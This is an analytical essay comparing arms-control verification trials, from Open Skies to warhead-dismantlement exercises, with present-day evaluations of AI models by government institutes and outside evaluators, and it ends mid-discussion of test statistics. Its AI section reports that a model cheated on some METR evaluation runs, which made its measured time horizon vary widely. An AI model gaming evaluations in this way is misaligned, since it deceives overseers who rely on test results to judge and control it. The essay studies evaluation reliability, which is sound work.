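The talks stalled in 1990 and resumed in earnest only after the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, when the Soviet government became more willing to open its territory. On 16 January 1992 Hungary made the return flight over Canada, which was also an opportunity to test remote sensing equipment. The Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2010) reports that twenty-five states signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March, and credits the trial flights with showing that the idea was viable. Canada was one of the treaty's main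 promoters, but the claim seems fair for the first flight. The second took place only two months before the signing, too late to influence the basic agreement on sensors much.

The negotiators left a measurement problem for later trials to solve. The treaty allows a photographic camera to distinguish details about 30 centimetres apart, enough to tell a tank from a truck, but no finer. A camera records finer detail from lower down, so the inspectors have to work out how low the plane may fly. They do this by photographing black and white bars on the ground. If a camera can separate bars 20 centimetres wide from 2,000 metres, it should reach the 30-centimetre limit at about 3,000 metres, and the crew must stay above that height. Film, haze and contrast affect the result, so the states had to agree on how to run the tests and read the photographs.

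Signatories had almost ten years to practise before the Open Skies Treaty entered into force on 1 January 2002, the date given in UNIDIR's *Open Skies*. The treaty could not take effect until the states that had to accept the most flights over their territory ratified it. The United States ratified on 3 November 1993, but Russia and Belarus did not until 2001. Some Russian deputies distrusted NATO, particularly after it bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, and probably saw little reason to hurry. Meanwhile, Russia flew a trial mission over Canada in August 1997. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which carried out American inspections, a Ukrainian plane that year became the first military aircraft from the former Warsaw Pact to fly over the United States.

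States could get much of the benefit of Open Skies from these voluntary flights, which may have made ratification less urgent. But the flights also meant that crews, aircraft and procedures were ready when the treaty took effect.

### How the United States and Russia left Open Skies

By early October 2019, the Open Skies Treaty had 34 members, which had made 1,500 flights, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). Every member could obtain the images from these flights, so small countries without reconnaissance satellites had access to the same images as large ones.

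Open Skies observation flights worked, but the United States and Russia disagreed about access. From 2014 Russia allowed flights of no more than 500 kilometres over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. Russia said a long Polish flight had disrupted air traffic there. It also kept flights away from its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that Russia recognises as independent states. The United States called the limits a treaty violation and restricted Russian flights over its own territory in response.

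The Trump administration announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it left on 22 November. Officials cited Russia's conduct and argued that satellites could provide much of the same information. America's European allies had asked it to stay. Russia then sought a promise from the remaining members not to pass their images to the United States, but did not get one. After the Biden administration said in May 2021 that it would not rejoin, Russia completed its own withdrawal on 18 December.

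A test flight in 1990 could hardly have prevented this dispute, because Hungary wanted the Canadian plane to succeed and had no reason to close part of its airspace. The treaty remains in force among its other members, but the United States and Russia, the two countries it was most meant to open up, have left.

### Measuring a warhead without revealing it

START limited warheads by limiting the missiles and bombers that carried them. A country could legally store a warhead after removing it from a missile. To verify that the warhead had been permanently eliminated, inspectors would have to follow it through dismantlement and, at some point, confirm that the object in front of them was a nuclear weapon.

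In 1967 the United States rehearsed the inspection of its own warhead dismantlement in an exercise known as Field Test 34. The more access the inspectors had, the better they could tell real weapons from fakes, but the more secrets they learned. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists went aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea and detected the warhead of a cruise missile through its launch tube. The radiation they measured also revealed some of the materials inside. A detailed radiation spectrum could help a foreign expert work out how a weapon was built, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states from helping non-nuclear states make one.

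Engineers therefore designed the information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and displays only whether it passes or fails. The version developed for plutonium in the late 1990s works in the following steps:

1. The host puts a closed container into the device, so the inspectors never see the object.
2. One detector measures gamma rays. Each isotope, or variety, of plutonium emits them at characteristic energies, so the device can recognise plutonium and calculate the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Weapons material has little plutonium-240, and a ratio of no more than 0.1 is the usual test.
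3. Another detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and releases several neutrons at once, so the device can estimate its mass from the number of neutrons that arrive together.
4. A computer inside a shielded case combines the readings and compares the results with limits that both sides have agreed.
5. A green or red light shows whether the object passed each test. The device then erases the measurements.

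Suppose the limits are a ratio below 0.1 and a total mass above 2 kilograms. The detectors find a ratio of 0.06 and 120 grams of plutonium-240. Dividing 120 by 0.06 gives 2,000 grams of plutonium-239, so the total is 2.12 kilograms if there are only traces of other isotopes. The lights turn green, and the inspectors learn that the container holds more than 2 kilograms of weapons plutonium, but not the exact ratio, the exact mass or the shape.

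Hiding the numbers also hides any errors. A device with a random error of 5 percent will measure this object at below 2 kilograms, and so fail it, about one time in eight. A device that reads 10 percent low would fail it most of the time. An ordinary laboratory would look at the raw readings to find the cause, but the host can't release them. The two sides also can't calibrate the device openly on a warhead, so they have to use unclassified samples, which may be quite unlike the objects they want to verify.

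### The Trilateral Initiative

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had promised to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify plutonium and uranium from weapons, and officials needed a practical way to do it. On 17 September 1996 the agency's head, Hans Blix, met the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet technical team in Nevada in 1988. The Acronym Institute's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative* (1997) reproduces the agency's statement that they launched the initiative at that meeting. Their three organisations developed the verification approach together.

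The agency's normal safeguards would not work because its inspectors check civilian nuclear plants by measuring the amount and composition of their material, which a weapons state wants to keep secret. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who headed the agency's office for the project, describes the aim as a system for material still in classified form. Once a state had submitted the material, it could not take it back for weapons, and the agency would monitor it indefinitely.

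Technical experts from all three sides provisionally agreed on the requirements for the plutonium device. Lawyers drafted a model verification agreement, and officials discussed how to pay for the inspections. In 2000 the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference called on the parties to complete the work and put it into practice.

The United States and Russia ended the Trilateral Initiative in 2002. George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had taken office by then, and neither government wanted to continue. Thomas Shea, a former official of the project, later wrote in a conference summary that the new administrations decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Shea had reason to regret its end, but his account is consistent with the treaty the two governments signed in May 2002, which was to reduce deployed warheads by about two thirds and contained no verification measures.

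The device wasn't finished when the initiative ended, but that doesn't seem enough to explain why the governments stopped. They could have kept paying for development, as they had for six years. Scientists continued to work on the device and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but the governments did not return to the talks.

### Norway and Britain swap roles

At the 2005 review conference, Britain offered to work with other countries on verifying warhead dismantlement, and Norway accepted. The two countries began research in 2007, according to the UK government's *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012). They wanted to know whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify another's disarmament without learning how to build a bomb.

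In their first exercises, Norway played "Torland", a country with nuclear weapons, and Britain played "Luvania", a country without them. Playing each other's part made each side think about the other's problems, and because the mock weapons and buildings were in Norway, no British secrets were at risk. The Luvanian inspectors made a preparatory visit in December 2008 and negotiated what they would be allowed to do. In June 2009 they monitored the dismantlement of a mock weapon, in which a radioactive cobalt source replaced plutonium. The two countries also field-tested, for the first time, two information barriers they had designed together. In 2010 they reversed roles, and a Norwegian team visited a British site where real safety and security rules hindered the inspectors.

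The exercises showed that experts from countries with and without nuclear weapons could design the equipment and negotiate the procedures together. However, the equipment only had to identify cobalt behind a barrier, which is much easier than measuring a warhead. The exercises therefore did not show that it could assess an unfamiliar mass of plutonium.

The Americans and British ran their own exercise in 2010 and 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* summarises a later review by scientists at Los Alamos, which found that confidence between hosts and inspectors was easy to disrupt. The two countries were close allies and had worked on warhead verification together since 2000, so rivals would presumably find it harder to maintain that confidence.

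### Two problems that remain

The host must be sure that an information barrier leaks no secrets, so it wants to examine the device before use and keep it afterwards. The inspectors also want to examine it after use, to be sure that the green light reflects a real measurement. But a device that has measured a real warhead may retain secret data, so the host is unlikely to let them take it away.

Britain and Norway tried to reduce this problem by jointly designing simple hardware and software. Another method is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. If the host has rigged one of ten devices, there is only a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors will use that one on the warhead. If the host has rigged all ten, taking any of them apart could reveal the tampering. But the inspectors might not recognise a well-hidden change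 to a chip. The 1990 protocol on nuclear testing used a similar arrangement, with two sets of equipment, to reassure the host.

The other problem is proving that the object is a real warhead. A box holding two kilograms of weapons plutonium would turn the same lights green as a weapon containing that amount. A country with spare plutonium could therefore have inspectors watch it dismantle fakes while it kept the real warheads. The device could instead compare each object with the radiation pattern of a known warhead, but inspectors would first need a warhead they trusted. They could take one from a randomly chosen missile in service and keep it sealed and in view until it is measured. That warhead would probably be real, since a country is unlikely to put fakes on many of the missiles it relies on. START inspections provide part of this method, but inspectors would still have to keep an unbroken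 watch from the missile to the dismantlement hall.

### Exercises since 2017

Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States held the LETTERPRESS exercise in 2017 at RAF Honington, an air force station in England. NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* describes a larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which has brought together 25 countries with and without nuclear weapons. France and Germany organised two exercises within the partnership, in September 2019 and April 2022.

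These trials concentrated on the stage when the host takes a warhead apart out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors rehearsed checking that no nuclear material had gone missing during this stage, but nobody simulated the dismantling itself. They used an absence measurement, in which inspectors check the empty room before the work starts, monitor what goes in and out, and check afterwards that nothing remains. Showing that a room contains no plutonium is easier than describing a piece of plutonium and reveals far less about the weapon.

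The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) held a tabletop exercise on transporting and storing warheads in Brussels in June 2022, with more than 50 participants from 19 countries (NTI, 2022). IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*, which covers a different exercise, concludes that existing and foreseeable methods should make multinational monitoring of dismantlement possible, but that tough challenges remain. The participants were judging methods that their own group had developed, and no nuclear state had submitted a warhead to those methods under a binding agreement.

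### Why no treaty used the dismantlement methods

The European Leadership Network, a security policy group, attributes the absence of limits on warheads themselves from American and Russian treaties to the secrecy of warhead designs and the danger of spreading them. The exercises were meant to remove that obstacle, but a method can enter a treaty only if someone is negotiating one. Clinton and Yeltsin came closest to a treaty covering warheads in March 1997, when they agreed that a future START III should include measures on warhead stocks and destruction. Their governments never completed it, and the Trilateral Initiative lost its most likely use.

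In 1989, START had agreed totals, a draft text and negotiators who could decide how to act on each trial result. They could replace an elaborate tag with a production number and still conclude the treaty. The dismantlement experts, by contrast, had no deadline and no one to tell them how much doubt was acceptable, so they could keep finding problems indefinitely.

This doesn't prove that a draft treaty makes a trial succeed. Leaders who have opened negotiations have usually decided that they want an agreement, and that decision may explain both the trial and the ratification. A draft also doesn't guarantee a treaty. The Open Skies talks stalled for more than a year after the Canadian flight and needed a political change in Moscow to recover, and the biological weapons talks failed despite having a long draft.

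The dismantlement exercises have preserved expertise and given countries without nuclear weapons a part in the work, but their prospects of leading to a treaty soon are poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 after its only permitted extension. Britain and Norway had presented their results at earlier review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the 2026 conference failed in its final stage. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) also reports that Trump said Xi Jinping had responded very positively on nuclear talks, but that China had made no commitments.

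## What separates the trials that led to ratified treaties from those that did not

A draft treaty helped the START negotiators make use of their trials, but the biological weapons protocol failed even though it also had a draft. The table compares all nine cases, four of which ended with a treaty in force. A dash means that the case did not reach that stage or that the point was not relevant to it.

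| Case and trials | Question in dispute | Could the trials answer it? | Did the objecting side take part? | Text on the table? | Legislature's objection | Ratifications needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early test ban talks: US explosions of 1958 | How small an explosion can distant stations identify? | In part | No, Americans measured alone | Experts' report only | – | – | 1963 treaty omits underground tests |
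| Threshold Test Ban: joint explosions of 1988 | Did Soviet tests exceed 150 kilotons, and could outsiders measure them on site? | Largely | Yes | Treaty of 1974, protocol under negotiation | No on-site measurement (1987) | 2 | In force 1990 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: trial inspections from 1988 | Can inspectors check a site without learning its secrets? | Yes, at honest sites | Yes, governments and firms | Draft since 1984 | Small violations, states outside the treaty, firms' rights | Any 65 | In force 1997 |
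| US–Soviet chemical agreement: visits and planned trials | How to inspect, and how to pay for destruction? | Only the first part | Yes | Signed 1990 | – | 2 | Never in force |
| START: trial measures from 1989 | How many warheads does each missile carry? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little (93–6) | 2, later 5 | In force 1994 |
| Open Skies: flights of 1990 and 1992 | Whose planes, which sensors, which areas? | Hardly | Not the Soviet Union | Not at the first flight | Distrust of NATO (Russia) | States open to the most flights | In force 2002 |
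| Comprehensive test ban: seismic tests of 1984–96 | Can a network find every test, and will weapons last without testing? | First in part, second no | Governments yes, senators no | From 1994 | Very small tests, ageing weapons | 44 named states | Signed 1996, not in force |
| Biological protocol: trial visits of the 1990s | Does this site serve a weapons programme? | In part | No known American site | Draft from 1997 | – | Never settled | Talks ended 2001 |
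| Warhead dismantlement: work since 1996 | Is this object a real warhead? | In part | US and Russia until 2002 | Model agreement only | – | – | No treaty |

Even nine cases can rule out some explanations, because one clear counterexample shows that a factor isn't necessary or isn't sufficient for a treaty. The same cases are much weaker evidence that an explanation is right.

### Mature methods

The comprehensive test ban shows that a mature verification method is not enough to bring a treaty into force. Scientists had been testing its seismic network for twelve years when the treaty opened for signature, and thirty years later the treaty has still not taken effect.

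A mature verification method isn't necessary for ratification either. The American CORRTEX readings from Nevada differed from the seismic estimate, yet two years later no senator voted against the treaty limiting tests to 150 kilotons. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, nobody could promise to find a hidden tonne of nerve agent. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspections.

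Some writers on AI agreements have claimed more for technology than these cases support. Scher and Thiergart write that effective verification could be a catalyst for agreements because it has been one before. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, credit new ways of verifying missiles with eventually making possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty). Both reports cite work by Henrietta Toivanen, but she reached a more modest conclusion in her case study of that treaty, *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*. She found that technical preparedness had an important effect, "but only after a period of latency". Researchers had developed the methods before the negotiators took up verification, so the methods were ready when the politics changed, but they did not speed up that change as a catalyst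 would have.

The wait has been much longer for warheads. American laboratories began working in the early 1990s on ways to protect design secrets during radiation measurements, according to the Arms Control Association's *Verification on the Road to Zero*. In 2014 a group of physicists proposed firing neutrons at the objects under inspection and measuring only the differences between the objects. Their calculations suggested that inspectors could detect missing material without learning anything about the design. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes the proposal and adds that the Pentagon saw little prospect of significant negotiated cuts. Toivanen (2017) hoped in her undergraduate thesis that such methods would make deeper cuts possible, but no treaty has used one yet.

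Better instruments can make an agreement harder to reach. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that most recent research on monitoring technology considers the gain in transparency but ignores the added security risk. A sensor that can find a hidden missile may also reveal much else about the base, so the host may refuse it.

### Willing leaders

Political will is the factor most likely to be necessary, since none of the four successful treaties took effect while the leaders of a main party opposed it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before verification design can matter.

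The evidence of political will has to predate the outcome, and for all four treaties it does. Gorbachev opened his nuclear test site to American instruments. The two superpowers agreed to try out START's inspections while still negotiating the treaty. Bush promised to give up chemical retaliation. The Soviet government became more willing to open its territory after the coup of August 1991, but Open Skies was signed only seven months later, so this evidence is hardly independent of the outcome.

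Wanting an agreement wasn't enough, though. Bush and Gorbachev wanted their agreement on chemical weapons, but Moscow couldn't afford to carry it out. Clinton wanted a complete nuclear test ban but couldn't get it through the Senate.

The will to reach an agreement can also come from people with different aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and military advantage at once, and it questions the habit of treating negotiations as a sign that states are becoming more cooperative. For example, some supporters of the 150-kiloton treaty saw it as a step towards a complete test ban, while Frank Gaffney, the former Pentagon official, saw the work on monitoring as a way to delay one.

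People who don't want a treaty can also present their reluctance as technical doubt. In a paper on space weapons, the Aerospace Corporation (2024) worries that governments will use verification as a "convenient excuse" for giving up on arms control. A trial can't overcome this reluctance, because if it resolves one doubt, opponents will raise another.

### Legislatures

Domestic ratification politics accounts for only one of the five failures, the comprehensive test ban, which the Senate rejected. No legislature defeated the other four attempts. Some treaties were ratified despite known opposition. In 1987, 34 senators were ready to block the 150-kiloton treaty, but in 1990 none voted against it. The Clinton administration had to postpone the vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1996 but won it seven months later.

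Trent Lott, who led the Senate majority for both votes, had supported the chemical convention, which a general dislike of treaties can't explain. Critics abroad nevertheless took the 1999 vote as a sign of American "exceptionalism", as Bower (2008) notes.

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) offers a more useful explanation. In the model, the president and a few specialist senators can tell whether a rival will keep its promises, but most senators can't. If the president is known to favour arms cuts, these senators have little reason to trust his assurances, because he might sign a treaty even if he expected the other side to cheat. He therefore needs the endorsement of a hawkish specialist. That endorsement can persuade other senators even when they know the president won it through concessions, usually more spending on weapons the treaty doesn't limit.

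Kreps and colleagues test the idea on two pairs of treaties. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush easily won approval for their treaties. Barack Obama had to promise a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal to win approval for New START. Jimmy Carter had come close to a similar bargain over SALT II when a series of crises made the Soviet Union look more dangerous and increased the concessions he needed to make for approval.

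The votes in the table follow the same pattern. Under George H. W. Bush, the 150-kiloton treaty and START passed almost without opposition. Clinton had to accept 28 conditions and give up an independent arms control agency to get the chemical convention approved. In 1999 Richard Lugar and John Warner, two Republicans whose endorsement would have carried weight, voted against the test ban. It failed even though the chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported it, which fits the view of Kreps and colleagues that military backing is necessary but not always enough. However, the two testing treaties differed in more than the president's party, since the 150-kiloton treaty only limited the size of explosions and the test ban would have ended them.

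If Kreps and colleagues are right, a trial matters in the Senate mainly because of what the specialists learn from it. Few senators could have judged the 1988 readings themselves, so most of them probably relied on colleagues such as members of the Intelligence Committee.

### Questions that a measurement can answer

The remaining explanation is that a trial helps by settling a disputed fact that is holding up the treaty. Open Skies took effect even though its first flight settled none of the main disputes, so a treaty can succeed without this. The explanation fits the other eight cases, since trials could answer most of the question holding up the treaty in the three other successes but in none of the five failures.

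The kind of question each trial had to answer is only part of the explanation. Instruments can measure how many kilotons an explosion released. Whether a laboratory is defensive depends on its owners' intentions, so two honest inspectors could agree about every object in the building and still disagree about its purpose. To judge whether the United States can rely on its weapons without testing them, experts can estimate the chance of a fault, but senators have to decide how large a chance they will tolerate.

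Harack and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, excluding agreements about intent and considering only those whose terms have observable consequences. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that inspectors can confirm perfect compliance with a technical rule without showing that the rule addresses the danger that prompted it.

Used alone, the kind of question sorts only five of the nine cases correctly. The 150-kiloton treaty, START and the chemical convention turned mostly on matters of fact and took effect, while the biological protocol and the complete test ban ran into questions of intent and risk. But three factual questions led nowhere:

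- In 1958 the strength of the seismic signals was measurable, but only Americans had measured it.
- The size of the Soviet chemical stockpile was measurable, but the obstacle was money.
- Whether a container holds a real warhead is a matter of fact, but secrecy keeps inspectors from looking inside.

Open Skies is the fourth case that doesn't fit the simpler distinction, because its negotiators were bargaining over access and had no central fact to establish. The simpler distinction therefore fits the cases less well than the full explanation, which also takes into account whether both sides accept the answer to the factual question and whether that question is what is holding up the treaty.

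Negotiators can also replace a hard question for inspectors with an easier one. START's inspectors only had to count covered objects, and the chemical convention's inspectors could look for traces of listed chemicals and rely less on guesses about a factory's purpose. The comprehensive test ban made the question harder by forbidding explosions of any size. Negotiators who want a treaty will look harder for a question that inspectors can answer, so the choice of question depends partly on political will.

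Some weapons are easier to verify than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined 24 military technologies, asking how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely armies and industry use the technology. Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few other uses, so inspectors can check them without seeing much else. States have reached agreements on almost none of the technologies that are both hard to recognise and widely used, such as drones and cyber weapons. Biological and chemical weapons are also hard to tell from civilian products, but the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could at least list the chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology limits which agreements states can design, not that it decides the outcome.

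### Secrecy against transparency

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that secrecy is the main obstacle to arms control. A deal needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but the same monitoring may reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. If no level of monitoring can expose cheating without revealing too much, the two sides can't make a deal.

Their model begins with a country that could secretly arm and a rival that watches from outside, without inspectors. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal is possible if

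[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total gain from having a deal, G is what the cheater would gain by arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

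Suppose λ is 0.1, G is 6 and k is 0.1, so that cheating has an expected net gain of 0.5. If S is 2 and τ is 0.1, the left side is 0.19 × 2, or 0.38, which is too low to deter cheating. Better monitoring that raises τ to 0.8 lifts the left side to 1.64, and a deal becomes possible. A more valuable deal can also be enough, since raising S to 3 with τ still at 0.1 lifts the left side to 0.57, just above 0.5. Good monitoring and a strong interest in the agreement can therefore partly substitute for each other, which may be one reason why neither explains the cases alone.

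Inspectors raise τ, but they also see other things, and Coe and Vaynman's full model includes that risk. Their example is the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. In the second round it asked for access to only one missile factory and devised a sensor that would recognise banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing details of the others. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals objected to inspections mostly to protect themselves from embarrassment. The two sides signed once they both thought the risk was small.

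Trials can help governments discover how large that risk is, as Britain's rehearsals at its nuclear sites did.

The theory fits the comprehensive test ban less well. Seismic stations reveal little about weapon design, yet the treaty is still not in force. Coe and Vaynman write that domestic politics is difficult only because states refuse the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. But more intrusive monitoring would not have reassured the treaty's opponents in 1999 who worried about ageing American weapons.

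The model also assumes that monitoring never makes an honest country look guilty. The dispute over Soviet yields was about whether it had done so. The 1988 experiment was valuable partly because it could help clear a country of a false charge, a benefit the model leaves out.

### The thaw of 1987–1992

Negotiators completed the texts of all four successful treaties between June 1990 and September 1992. In May 1991 the Office of Technology Assessment was already describing inspections and other cooperative monitoring as a "regular feature" of arms control agreements. A rule based only on dates, that texts completed between 1987 and 1992 would take effect and all other attempts would fail, gives the right outcome in eight of the nine cases, as many as the best explanation so far. The exception is the US–Soviet chemical agreement.

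Timing alone doesn't explain the difference, which may have come from uncertainty about a rival's intentions rather than from better relations. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval in a rival country can lead to agreements because it makes other governments less sure what that country wants. Governments that had been certain it would cheat may now risk a deal, but only with intrusive monitoring. Those that had trusted it may add some light reporting as a precaution.

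On this view, governments wanted strong verification in the late 1980s because they still doubted each other. At a meeting with Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued about how much verification the missile treaty needed and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty three months later. In February 1988, six months before the Nevada explosion, George Shultz told colleagues that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness of inspections against America's own security.

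Vaynman's argument about upheaval fits the 1988 experiment better than growing friendship does, because governments that fully trusted each other would not have needed to put cables beside each other's bombs. But upheaval doesn't always help. The visits to Russian biological sites failed despite the Soviet collapse, and the Trilateral Initiative ended soon after Washington and Moscow changed presidents. States have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as in better ones, according to War on the Rocks, an online journal on security policy.

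The thaw also can't explain what the treaties contain. It made foreign inspectors acceptable in general, but random selective access, which the chemical convention mentions, came out of the British trials.

### Trials as a symptom of will

Governments that already want a treaty have the most reason to fund a trial. If they later ratify the treaty because they wanted it from the start, trials will often come before treaties without having caused them.

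Two cases suggest that a trial doesn't make governments willing to agree to a treaty, and that willing governments can sometimes reach one without a trial. In the 1980s, the Geneva seismologists' results did not persuade the Reagan administration to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests. In Coe and Vaynman's account of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the negotiators redesigned the inspections and Soviet leaders reassessed the risk, and no joint trial plays any part.

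There is better evidence that trials changed the terms that willing governments agreed to. Random selective access is the clearest example, and the joint explosions probably made it easier for the Soviet Union to accept regular measurements.

### Trials that raise the bar

A trial can also make a treaty harder to reach. In 1988 Lamb warned that the public might come to see accuracy within a factor of 1.3 as a requirement for every later limit on testing, even though a lower limit might not need such accuracy. He suspected that officials might have chosen 1.3 only because they thought CORRTEX could do no better. He also feared that CORRTEX would come to seem indispensable. It was unreliable below several tens of kilotons, so insisting on it could have ruled out any treaty with a much lower limit.

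Lamb's warning remains largely untested. The next testing treaty was a complete ban, and its negotiators relied on a monitoring network that did not include CORRTEX. In 1999 senators did demand more than that network could deliver, but mainly because the treaty banned explosions of every size. The United States and the Soviet Union never concluded the low-limit treaty Lamb had in mind, but the preference for a complete ban explains that at least as well as his warning does.

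The American explosions of 1958 did more obvious harm, because their results led Washington to ask for more inspections on Soviet territory. Trials also take time, and the political situation may get worse in the meantime, as it did during the Trilateral Initiative.

### Nine cases and many possible causes

These cases are far from independent. Negotiators completed all four successful treaties while George H. W. Bush was president, and Jesse Helms played a leading part in the Senate's handling of three of the nine cases. We could therefore mistake the effects of that period or those people for effects of the trials.

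A factor can also match the outcomes by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each case had the factor, it would agree with the outcome in at least eight of the nine cases about 2 percent of the time (10 ÷ 512). Someone who tried twenty such factors would have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one that did so well.

The explanations based on the calendar and on blocking questions both fit eight cases, but both benefit from hindsight, since it is much easier to say what was holding up a treaty once the outcome is known. The strongest exception is the 150-kiloton treaty, because the 34 senators had demanded on-site measurement in writing before the experiment took place. No senator made a comparable written demand that the seismic tests could have met.

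A larger set of cases would help, but Vaynman's 225 agreements include no failed talks, so they can't show by themselves why other talks failed. The most informative trials would be ones that a government had to hold whether or not it wanted a treaty. Congress ordered such trials of biological inspections in 1999, but two administrations ignored the order.

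## What the cases imply for trial evaluations of AI models

No treaty limits the capabilities of AI models, but any treaty that did would need a way to measure them. The usual way is an evaluation, in which testers give a model tasks and score what it does. Government institutes already run some evaluations jointly, and outside groups run others with the developers' permission. These evaluations are the closest thing in AI to the verification trials that states held before arms treaties, although no governments are known to be negotiating a treaty that would use the results.

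### Joint tests by government institutes

Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of government AI institutes in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had just led a pilot test of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could run an identical copy. The institutes tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering questions about a text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, even though they all tested the same model.

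Singapore led a second exercise early in 2025. The testers gave two models with published weights more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, to see whether the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests worked equally well in each. Their effectiveness varied with the language and the kind of harm. The scoring was also uneven, because the institutes used both human reviewers and another AI model to judge the answers, and the two did not always agree.

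A third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents, models that carry out a series of actions with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in what the models could do, much like the Geneva seismologists in their 1984 test.

Like the seismologists, the institutes are building shared methods without a treaty in prospect. But the seismologists' group included both superpowers, whereas China was not a founding member of the AI network and the United States is not among the participants named for the two later exercises.

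### Outside and embedded evaluators

An outsider needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Developers have given this permission to the UK AI Security Institute and to private groups such as METR, Apollo and SecureBio. FAR.AI, a research organisation that co-hosted a workshop on the subject in May, reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that these evaluators often have few resources and see little of how developers build their models. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that they usually get "black-box" access, which lets them question a model but not examine its weights or training data.

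On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that AI companies accept embedded evaluators from outside organisations. He committed Anthropic to doing so even if no other company did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through its training, while a visiting one typically sees a nearly finished model. START similarly placed foreign monitors permanently at the gates of missile factories.

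The missile monitors, however, worked under a treaty. A company can withdraw a voluntary pledge, and a foreign government has no right to see what the evaluators find. Embedded evaluators might give the American government and public more confidence in American companies, but Beijing would still have to rely on what the Americans told it.

### One model with several scores

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Counting these runs as failures gives a shorter horizon than counting them as successes. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

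The highest of these figures is about 24 times the lowest, whereas the argument over remote measurements of Soviet tests concerned a factor of two or three. If a treaty limited models to a 40-hour horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol would comply under one scoring rule and break the limit under the other two. Running more tests would not help until the two sides agreed on what counts as success.

The test software can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments that people can solve without instructions. A model takes the test through a harness, which is software that passes it each puzzle and manages what it can remember. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

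Both scores are useful. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies, but a government worried about misuse should probably care more about the higher score, since a capable attacker would use the best software available.

Unlike an explosion, which has one true yield even if nobody knows it, a model has no single level of ability apart from the software, time and computing power that testers give it. Governments would have to define those conditions before they could calibrate their measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen.

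This difference is real but smaller than it looks. American and Soviet experts had no undisputed standard for measuring nuclear yield in 1988 either, so their governments agreed on one. Two governments could likewise agree on a test harness and a scoring rule for AI models.

### How many runs are enough

Models don't respond identically every time, so testers have to repeat a task. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a computer network, one result was 3 successes in 10 runs and another was 6 in 10. The second looks twice as good, but the 95 percent intervals, which show the success rates reasonably consistent with each result, overlap widely:

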